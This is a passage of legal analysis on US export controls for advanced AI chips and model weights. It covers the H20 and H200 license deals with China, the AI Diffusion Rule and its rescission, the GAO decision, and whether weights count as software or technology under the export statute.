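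Few of the approved chips reached China at first. Records released by a House committee show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China's own import licensing was one obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August.

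By November Nvidia had again stopped shipping AI chips to China. It had sold China $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the latest quarter, but it left such sales out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

### Licenses in exchange for revenue

In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that, as part of the government's terms for these sales, Nvidia would give it 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. AMD accepted the same share for its MI308 chip. The White House press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it.

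On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, at 25 percent. The rule BIS published in January contains no payment, percentage or revenue share, although an analysis on JD Supra treats it as the implementation of that announcement.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the administration raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time as the January rule. It imposed the new 25 percent duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President adjust imports on national security grounds. The duty exempted chips for use in American data centers.

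Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States to have a realistic chance of a license. It is tested there, and its entry triggers the tariff. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, although customs officers assess the tariff on the value at import, which may be well below the sale price.

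### The bar on license fees

Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code bars anyone from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application or a request for any other authorization under the export rules.

The government can answer that a share of revenue is not a fee of this kind. Nvidia would pay nothing to apply and would owe money only if BIS granted the license and a customer bought the chips. On this reading, Congress wanted to stop BIS from making exporters pay for its paperwork, not to bar payments that depend on later sales. The Secretary also has express power to attach conditions to licenses, and the Act does not expressly exclude financial ones.

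Critics have the better reading of the H20 arrangement, which is that the payment is a prohibited fee. "In connection with" is broad, and considering an application includes deciding whether to grant it. If officials approve a license only when the applicant promises 15 percent, the promise is connected with that decision even though the money comes later. The 1979 export statute barred fees for the "submission or processing" of an application, and in 2018 Congress added "consideration". A general power to impose conditions is a poor basis for a charge that a specific provision forbids.

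The H200 tariff is harder to challenge under this section. It has its own statutory basis, customs officers collect it, and importers owe it even if they never apply for an export license. A challenger would have to show that the tariff and the license policy are in substance one transaction. Trump's December announcement and the requirement to bring the chips through the United States are both good evidence for that. The government would reply that testing the chips in the United States has a real security purpose, since it lets a laboratory confirm that they are no more powerful than the license allows.

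### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution forbids Congress to tax goods exported "from any State", and the Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it held that exporters did not have to pay a harbor charge based on the value of their cargo. The government may charge exporters for a service only if the charge fairly matches the service, and the harbor charge failed because cargo value is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a port.

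A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect, because it rises with the price of the chips while the work of reviewing an application does not. The more the payment resembles a fee for handling a license, the more clearly section 4815(c) forbids it, but making it less like such a fee makes it look more like a tax.

The companies' agreement to pay doesn't fully answer the objection that the payments are an export tax. A tax is compulsory, and Nvidia could have kept its money by not selling to China, but any exporter can avoid an export tax the same way. The government's fuller argument is that it could have refused the licenses outright, so it could attach conditions to them. Courts have often rejected that reasoning when the conditions require someone to give up a constitutional protection, though they have rarely had occasion to apply that principle to the ban on export taxes.

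The government has a better defense of the H20 deal, based on where the chips ship from. The constitutional ban protects articles exported "from any State", and an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China has not left any American state. The constitutional claim looks weak for those shipments, and critics would do better to rely on section 4815(c), which applies wherever the chip is.

The H200 arrangement reverses this. Those chips do leave from the United States, but the charge applies when they enter, and Congress may tax imports. The Court explained in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) that the ban concerns duties imposed on goods because of their exportation or intended exportation. Under that test, a general tariff would be lawful even if some of the goods later left the country. A tariff that exempts chips for American data centers but applies to chips that must enter the country to qualify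 for sale to China is much closer to a duty on intended exports. It would be closer still if the importer could not recover the duty when the chips left. The government can point out that the tariff also covers some chips that stay in the country for uses that are not exempt. Whether a court treats the tariff as an import duty or as an export tax collected early could depend on how many such chips there are.

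## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 applied mainly to China and other countries that the United States considers security risks. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to the whole world and introduced a control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January, though companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure of their duties and caused problems for BIS.

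"Diffusion" here means the spread of advanced AI from country to country. BIS reasoned that a hostile government can get a powerful model either by training one, which takes thousands of advanced chips, or by obtaining the weights of a model someone else has trained. The rule therefore regulated where companies could put large clusters of chips and copies of the best models' weights. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API.

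### Three groups of countries

Under the rule, a company needed a license to send a chip covered by 3A090.a, or a server containing one, to any country. The effect on a buyer depended on where it was located and headquartered.

Eighteen allies and partners got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered in these countries could generally buy chips under a license exception, but each buyer had to sign a certification promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies based outside the group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* calls the eighteen exempt, which is accurate except for this requirement.

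BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5) and Macau. The same presumption applied to companies with headquarters or a parent there, so a Singapore firm with a parent in Beijing would have had little chance of buying chips in any country.

All other countries, about 120 by Digital Policy Alert's count, faced limits on quantity. Lawyers usually call them "Tier 2", as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) did in a client alert. They included Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland. A buyer in one of these countries had three main options:

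- It could place small orders under a license exception, up to a yearly limit per buyer.
- It could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its total allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse.
- It could apply to become an approved data-center operator for that country, which meant accepting security rules and audits in return for a much higher limit.

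BIS expressed the limits in TPP, added up over all the chips. At about 15,800 per H100, they convert as follows:

| Limit | Total TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
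| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country allocation was a ceiling on the total number of chips installed, not a yearly quota. BIS counted only chips shipped under ordinary licenses, so small orders and approved operators' chips did not count toward it. A government could get up to double its allocation by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips.

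Companies based in the United States or one of the eighteen countries could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. Each company could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If the California company owned the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, it could have installed up to 28,000 of them in Malaysia.

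A country's full allocation of 50,000 H100s could have trained a model at 10^26 operations, the threshold at which BIS's control on weights began, provided one company controlled all the chips. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at its peak, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to reach the threshold, and the small-order quantity of 1,700 would take nearly five years. BIS relied on the leading developers to keep building larger clusters. It set the limits for approved operators to stay about twelve months behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need.

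### The control on model weights

The new control list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training compute as a rough proxy for capability because developers know it in advance and models have tended to improve as it grows. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge. The entry also assumed that weights are "technology," which is a separate question.

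For most language models, the rule's method of counting comes down to:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction is counted.

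If the California company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10^25 operations. That is 60 percent of the threshold, so the entry would not cover the weights. If the company used 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the entry would cover the weights.

Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, and in some cases so did the training of another model. Developers can make a cheap model much better by training it on text generated by an expensive one. Under 4E091, if more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. If the company's smaller run relied on such data from a closed model trained with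 8 × 10^25 operations, neither model would reach the threshold alone, but the new one would count as at least 1.4 × 10^26.

### Open models and the moving threshold

The entry did not cover published weights, however powerful the model. A developer could therefore post its weights for anyone to download but would need a license to sell them privately to a Brazilian bank. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) worry that a terrorist group might obtain a single copy. BIS excluded published weights because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and thought open models' benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being.

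BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. If that number were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with fewer operations would be exempt. The threshold did not depend on who had released the open model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a good enough model.

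The moving threshold also affected companies that adapted open models. Their versions stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. With a moving threshold of 3 × 10^26, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. (The rule's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry is the operative text.)

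### Who could receive the weights

BIS applied a presumption of denial to any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the eighteen favored countries. A license exception let recipients headquartered inside that group keep weights anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, as long as the storage site met security standards. The California company could have put a working copy in Ireland, or in its own data center in Malaysia, without a license. It also would not have needed a license for its Indian engineer, because the rule exempted regular permanent employees of such companies from its deemed export requirement for weights.

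The security standards covered slow theft over a network as well as break-ins. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces them in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. Any interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte. Copying a terabyte in six months takes only about 63 kilobytes per second, so the API requirement would have applied to almost any ordinary connection.

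### Weights trained abroad

BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The corresponding rule for chips depends on whether the factory that makes them uses American technology. For weights, BIS treated the data center as the factory and its AI chips as the essential equipment.

If a French developer had trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s, the rule would have made the weights subject to the EAR because the chips are, even if no American had worked on the model. The developer could have used the license exception to store the weights in France, but would have needed a license to send them to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model later on Chinese chips would not have removed the weights from American jurisdiction.

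BIS reasoned that nobody could do this much training without advanced chips, and that foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. That connection is real but indirect. American tools help make the chip in Taiwan, and the chip then performs the calculations that produce the weights in France. The data, methods and engineers may all be French. By the same reasoning, BIS could claim jurisdiction over a drug that a French company designed on H100s, if it wrote a control list entry for the drug's formula. The Act's undefined phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" doesn't clearly rule out such claims, but they are weaker than the claim over the chips themselves.

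### Training in the cloud

A foreign company can rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a model on them, and take the finished weights back to its own country. BIS addressed this in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists red flags that an exporter should investigate before going ahead. An exporter that ignores a red flag risks a finding that it knew about the violation.

Red flag 28 concerned providers that helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer headquartered outside the favored group. BIS warned of a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave the country without a license, in which case the provider might have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

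Under the official text, a provider with good reason to believe that the weights would stay in the United States could go ahead. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a National Law Review commentary by export lawyers, describes the provision as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export, but the text created no formal presumption. A cautious provider might well have treated it as one, since the penalties for aiding a violation can be heavy. The provision did not apply to training below the threshold, and it covered customers from Brazil or India as much as those from China.

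The legal theory behind it was fairly modest. BIS treated the later transfer of the weights, not the rental of the chips, as an export, and warned the provider about its part in that transfer. This left a gap. If the Singapore firm trained a model in Oregon, left the weights there and used the model over the internet, the weights would not have to cross a border.

BIS set firmer limits on some data centers as a condition of obtaining chips. Buyers in the eighteen countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. Approved operators accepted a similar ban. They could still offer API access and rent out chips for running finished models, and BIS promised not to restrict those services unless it imposed the same restrictions on data centers in the United States.

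### The sections of the Act behind the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security based the rule on the Act's general powers. It cited section 4812, on the President's power over items, and all sixteen of the Secretary's powers in section 4813(a). It did not cite the emerging-technology provision, although it described the most advanced AI models as a fast-moving technology with grave security risks. If model weights are an item under the Act, the Bureau can control them through its ordinary power to add items to the control list, without relying on that provision.

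BIS also cited section 4821(a), which exempts rules under the Act from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consider comments before acting. It asked for comments anyway and delayed compliance for four months, pointing to the Act's call for transparent and predictable controls. By mid-May, when the government had already abandoned the rule, the docket listed 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

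### The case for and against controlling friendly countries

The Act allows BIS to control exports to friendly countries, and BIS justified doing so mainly as a way to prevent diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. The argument is stronger for model weights, because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere.

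BIS also tried to show that it had followed the Act's instruction to focus controls on core technologies. The exceptions for the eighteen countries and for small orders let most ordinary trade continue, and approved operators could buy far more. A court that accepted that diversion was a risk would probably find the license requirement itself a reasonable response.

The country allocations are harder to defend. BIS gave the same allocation to every country without government assurances, so India, with more than a billion people, got no more than Malta. That seems a poor fit for a risk that varies by country. The list of favored countries also left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Portugal, although the Act names military cooperation with NATO allies as one of its purposes. A data-center company in Warsaw could face a cap that its competitor in Berlin did not, even though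 both were in the European Union's single market.

BIS said it had chosen governments that had taken steps against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared interests. The risk of diversion explains why BIS might want to inspect large orders from other countries, but it does not fully explain why BIS would refuse a trustworthy buyer because other buyers in the same country had already bought 50,000 chips.

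The limits on approved operators were also meant to keep their clusters about a year behind the frontier, even though these companies would have passed a security review. BIS's best argument is that capable models are dangerous if stolen, so having fewer places that can train them is safer. The objection is that this begins to look like protecting an American lead for its own sake, a goal with weaker support in the Act. Capping sales to about 120 countries also directly reduces the global competitiveness that the Act treats as the basis of that lead.

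No court ruled on these arguments before the government changed its mind.

### The press release of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced the "rescission" of the rule in a press release, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, on chips used to train AI models, ways to spot diversion, and the risks of using advanced Chinese chips.

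The announcement did not repeal the rule. An agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one, and Commerce said only that it planned to do so. The official press release said on its web page that Commerce had announced a rescission, while the PDF version said that it had initiated one. Many lawyers and journalists nonetheless wrote about the rule as if it were gone. National Law Review, for instance, concluded that the rescission had reopened the loophole for cloud training.

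### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. The answer matters because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rules can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove them.

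GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, found that the planned rescission in the press release was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule. It found that the press release's policy of not enforcing the rule was final, and concluded that this policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

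The Congressional Review Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. GAO found that the policy met each part of the definition because it was an agency statement, applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, concerned future conduct, and carried out a change of policy.

Commerce argued that the press release was only the start of a longer process, citing a test that courts use to decide whether an agency's action is final enough to sue over. GAO replied that this test concerns access to the courts and does not limit Congress's oversight. It also found that the instruction to enforcement staff was not preliminary, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or presented it as a draft.

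Commerce also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure, but only if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO compared the policy to a press statement in which the federal credit union regulator had dropped a duty to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had found in January 2026 that this statement was a rule too.

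Commerce could still cite a 2024 decision in which GAO found that the Education Department did not need to submit a twelve-month policy of sparing student borrowers penalties for missed payments, because the borrowers still owed the money. GAO itself stressed that the Diffusion Rule also remained legally in effect, so exporters' obligations arguably had not changed either. But the borrowers' debts kept growing and the Education Department planned to resume enforcement, whereas Commerce had no intention of ever applying the Diffusion Rule. GAO's distinction is therefore persuasive, although it depends more on the practical effect of Commerce's policy than on any change in exporters' formal duties.

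The decision had limited force. GAO cannot order Commerce to submit a rule, and a resolution of disapproval needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most courts have also held that companies cannot sue over a failure to comply with the Congressional Review Act.

### Where this left companies

From 15 May 2025 to 19 November 2026, the regulations required licenses that the government had said it would not demand. A company broke the rule as written if it shipped 5,000 H100s to a new data center in Poland without a license, or sent them to Germany without getting the buyer's certification.

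The risk of punishment was small but not zero, because later officials can change a policy of non-enforcement. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for an export violation, and repealing a regulation does not usually excuse people who violated it earlier. A company that had relied on the agency's public statement would have a good defense. Criminal charges would be especially hard to bring, because prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation. Careful companies may still have preferred to keep records showing that they would have qualified for one of the rule's exceptions.

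Declining to enforce the Diffusion Rule created a more serious problem for the government, because the rule had replaced parts of BIS's earlier controls and non-enforcement did not restore them. Since 2023, BIS had required licenses for advanced chips going to the overseas branches of Chinese companies. In the version that AGORA reproduces, the Diffusion Rule narrowed that end-use control to the weaker processors in 3A090.b and to high-bandwidth memory. BIS no longer needed it for the most powerful chips, because the new worldwide license requirement covered them. But if nobody was enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear what stopped a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from buying those chips.

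This may explain a dispute a year later. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that a license was required for any buyer whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself was located. Officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

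BIS had a good textual argument that sales to Chinese subsidiaries still required a license, because the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still law and covered those sales. But that argument relied on a rule BIS had publicly disowned. BIS also had to rely on the rule to restrict direct sales of the most powerful chips to China, because the worldwide requirement had replaced the earlier list of destinations for those chips. BIS seems to have treated non-enforcement as applying only to the burdens the Diffusion Rule had added. That policy was sensible, but the press release did not state it, and an exporter accused of selling to a Chinese subsidiary could have argued that it had no fair warning.

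### The formal rescission

BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its new rule on foreign data centers. It said the repeal formalized the rescission announced in its May 2025 press release, and that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. That statement would help a company that had relied on the press release, but it does not forgive past violations, and the repeal took effect only from the date of publication.

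For chips, the repeal ended both the worldwide license requirement and the country allocations. Morrison Foerster describes the return of the earlier country-group requirements, which filled the gap the Diffusion Rule had left in the regulatory text.

BIS did not replace the controls on model weights that it rescinded. It removed ECCN 4E091, the 10^26 threshold, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the warning to cloud providers. A company can now send the closed weights of its best model to most countries without a license, unless another entry covers them. BIS can still restrict weights through embargoes, end-use controls or a letter to the developer if they are an "item" under the Act. If they are not, the Act never gave BIS the power to create 4E091.

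## Whether model weights are an item the Act covers

BIS classified model weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091. Now that this entry is gone, any control on weights has to rely on the general definitions of "item", "software" and "technology", which officials wrote mainly for machines, programs and engineering documents.

### The definitions

An item can be a commodity, software or technology. The U.S. Code defines only technology, which includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". An item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List for the Act to cover it.

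The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supplied the missing definitions by regulation. Its *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply except technology and software. It defines software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and source code as a convenient way of expressing a process that a programming system can convert into object code for a machine to execute.

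The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) set the regulations' definition of technology before Congress passed the Act. That definition is broader than the Act's in that it lists operation, installation and repair separately, so information needed only to operate an item can count. It is also narrower, because it says technology "means" certain information where the Act says "includes", and the regulations do not cover information outside the definition. If weights are neither technology under that definition nor software, BIS would have to amend its regulations before it could control them.

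### "Necessary" and "required"

The Act and the EAR both use "necessary" in their definitions of technology. The EAR use "required" at the next step, when an exporter works out which technology the control list covers. The list controls technology that is "required" for the items on it, according to the rule as reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, is therefore only partly right in stating that the EAR use "required" where the Act uses "necessary".

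"Required", the harder test, covers only the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the list controls a product if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using production methods A, B and C can make a product that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the speed to 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer needs all five.

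Weights would probably pass this test. Suppose BIS listed any program that could find previously unknown security flaws at a certain rate. The California company has two models that run on the same code, and only one meets the threshold. They differ only in their weights, so the better model's weights are peculiarly responsible for its performance. But BIS has not listed any such program.

### The argument in three premises

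The argument for treating weights as technology is that they are information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

The first premise, that weights are "information", is fairly safe. Weights are a very long list of numbers, and BIS's examples of technology include tables, formulae and computer-aided design files. A company could object that "information" means something a person can learn from, and that nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers, but design files are also routinely read by machines. BIS's examples include "models" too, but this doesn't help the government because, as Mayer Brown points out, the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

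The second premise holds if the "something" is close enough to the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Diffusion Rule that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs, so running the model requires them. The premise holds even if another set of weights might work equally well. A blueprint is likewise technology for the engine part it describes, even if a factory could design a comparable part from scratch. The premise fails for more distant uses. Weights might help a chemist make a nerve agent, but chemists made nerve agents long before AI, so the weights are helpful but not necessary.

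The third premise is the difficult one, because a control on technology is normally defined by reference to another controlled item. Entry 4E001, for example, mostly covers technology for computers and software that other entries describe. In the neighboring entry, 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the trained parameters themselves and named no related item.

This omission is not fatal, since the Act requires only "an item", listed or not. BIS already controls technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software designed to get past a computer's defenses, although that software has no entry of its own. The government still has to say what item the weights are for, and several of the possible answers are poor:

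- **The chips.** They work perfectly well without any particular model.
- **Whatever users make with the model.** If weights were technology for every drug or program that a model helps to create, then a spreadsheet program would be technology for every bridge that engineers design with it.
- **A later model.** A developer who fine-tunes a model needs the original weights, and BIS treats a modified design as a new item. This works for a recipient who plans to adapt the model, but not for one who only wants to run it.

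A better answer is that the weights are information necessary to operate the program that runs them. The Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations" in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule. Software is an item under the Act, and this software cannot work without weights.

A good objection to this is that much of the code that runs a model will also run many others, so a particular set of weights is no more necessary to that code than a particular film is to a DVD player. The government could reply that the relevant program is the specific model, including its weights, but then the weights are part of the item and not information about it.

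Under a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) note to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), unclassified technology is subject to the regulations if it is "required" for a commodity or software that is itself subject to them. If a developer has published the code that runs its model, that code is no longer subject to the EAR, and the developer could argue that the weights are not either. This argument is weaker than it looks because BIS wrote the note largely to separate its own jurisdiction from the State Department's, and the Act has no such condition.

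### Weights as software

The objection about the DVD player leads the government to a second argument. If the weights are part of the program, they are part of software, which is an item. When the California company sends the complete model, both code and weights, to its server in Ireland, it is sending software under any ordinary meaning of the word. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, likewise considers AI models something governments may control as either software or technology, though it notes that dual-use lists organize both categories around particular items.

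The Act might not cover weights that a company sends without code to someone who already has the code. A program is ordinarily a sequence of instructions, and weights are numbers that the instructions work on, so a court could decide that weights alone are data, neither software nor technology. That seems unlikely, because the recipient still ends up with a working copy of the model, and exporters could otherwise easily avoid the law by sending the code and weights separately.

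Whether weights are an item matters even though no list entry covers them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the EAR have for more than 30 years prohibited sending any US-origin commodity, software or technology to someone the exporter knows will use it for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If weights are an item, this rule already prohibits a company from knowingly selling them to a nerve-agent program; otherwise, the government would have to rely on the separate rule against US persons supporting such weapons.

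### Comparisons with code, blueprints and people

The choice between software and technology matters most for the company's Indian engineer, because the deemed export rule leaves out object code.

In how people use them, model weights are most like object code. People can't read object code in practice, a machine executes it directly, and anyone who copies it gets everything the program can do. Sending it abroad is still an export of software. If weights are treated like object code, the company could need a license for its copy in Ireland, but not for letting the engineer see the weights in California.

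Weights resemble source code in that developers modify them directly. A company that buys weights can fine-tune them, whereas a company that buys a compiled program usually has to ask the seller for changes. But source code expresses a process in a form that a programmer can follow, while nobody can read a file of weights and explain how the model works out its answers.

A blueprint, the standard example of technology, shows an engineer how to make something. Weights are the finished result of training and do not show how to train another model. The company's notes on its data, training code and failed experiments fit the definition of technology better than the weights do, since a competitor could use them to produce its own model, but BIS's entry did not cover them.

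People often compare a model to a trained employee because training a model sounds like educating a person. Export law doesn't treat an employee, or the knowledge in an employee's head, as an item, but it can restrict the passing on of controlled knowledge. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on encryption technology, a release takes place when someone gives technical assistance that draws on US technology. The comparison is therefore relevant to a model's answers, which are also a kind of assistance. It helps little with weights because, unlike an employee, they can be copied onto a hard drive and sent abroad.

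The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, because weights and architecture together make up the entire working model. But that reason seems to support calling weights software equally well. The government has a stronger case that weights are some kind of item than that they are technology.

### The encryption precedent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has previously controlled intangible code for what it does, as with encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its control list states that BIS controls this software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value", and that it treats the software like encryption hardware for licensing purposes.

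BIS applies this distinction even to identical source code. According to BIS, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is. A computer can run the code on the disk almost at once, while someone has to type or scan the printed code first.

This precedent helps the government answer the objection that a string of numbers cannot be an item. These controls were already in the regulations when Congress passed the Act, and Congress defined "item" to include software without suggesting that encryption software should be excluded. Weights are also more purely functional than encryption code, because programmers read encryption code to learn from it and almost no one reads weights for that purpose.

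But the precedent differs from 4E091 in two ways. First, the encryption entry covers software that performs or simulates the functions of listed equipment, so BIS could point to a physical counterpart, but no listed machine does what a language model does. Second, BIS classed encryption programs as software. If the reason for controlling weights is what they do when a computer runs them, that is an argument for calling them software too, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are technology, which is a kind of information. The government would have trouble using both arguments in a case about a foreign employee, where the controls apply only to technology and source code.

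Keys that activate encryption are a closer precedent. Some products contain encryption that stays locked until the buyer enters a special key. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items designed to unlock it this way, and has parallel entries for equipment, software and technology with the same characteristics. Weights similarly make a program useful when it otherwise wouldn't be. The comparison isn't perfect, since a key only activates an ability the product already has, but it shows that BIS can put functional data in the technology group. As with encryption software, though, the key relates to another item on the list.

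### Published weights

Open weights are not subject to the EAR because the regulations exclude published material, which the public must be free to pass on. Ways to publish include libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy the information, according to *Published*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

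Weights on a download site do not qualify for the exclusion if each person who downloads them must promise to keep them private. Other cases are less clear, such as a license that allows copying but forbids military use. The exclusion concerns limits on dissemination, so a limit on use alone probably does not disqualify the weights.

Researchers get some protection before publication. The eCFR treats a "computer-readable dataset" or an algorithm as published when someone submits it to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided the sender intends it to become public if accepted. A university group could therefore share weights with a co-author in Brazil while they finish a paper. But under BIS's rule on fundamental research, results become subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to keep them proprietary, so the California company can't use that rule to exempt weights it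 keeps secret.

A company that guards its model weights as a trade secret does not publish them by selling access to the model, because subscribers receive the model's answers and cannot copy the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion for published information gives Anthropic a "plausible out" because the company had offered its model widely, but that offer did not include the weights. Charging a fee does not by itself rule out publication, since a scientific journal can charge for subscriptions and still be published.

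The exclusion is more promising if the government treats access to the model as the thing it controls, because access is exactly what the company sells to the public. The government can answer that a customer cannot pass the model on to others, and that a service that turns away users in certain countries is not open to any individual who wants it. Those are good answers, so the exclusion is probably not a complete defense even then. A company would do better to argue that access is not an item.

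This exclusion for published material comes from BIS's regulations, and the Act's definitions contain no similar exclusion. BIS has already narrowed it twice. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets special conditions. According to the eCFR, certain files for making guns also stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. Open weights are ready for a computer in much the same way, so BIS could try to write a third exception for dangerous ones. It would then face the limits on controlling informational materials, a serious free-speech challenge, and the practical problem that thousands of copies of a popular model may already be abroad.

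### Weights, running model or output

The government could apply export controls to the weights, the running model or particular outputs. These are easy to confuse because people call both of the first two "the model", and because officials are usually worried about the outputs.

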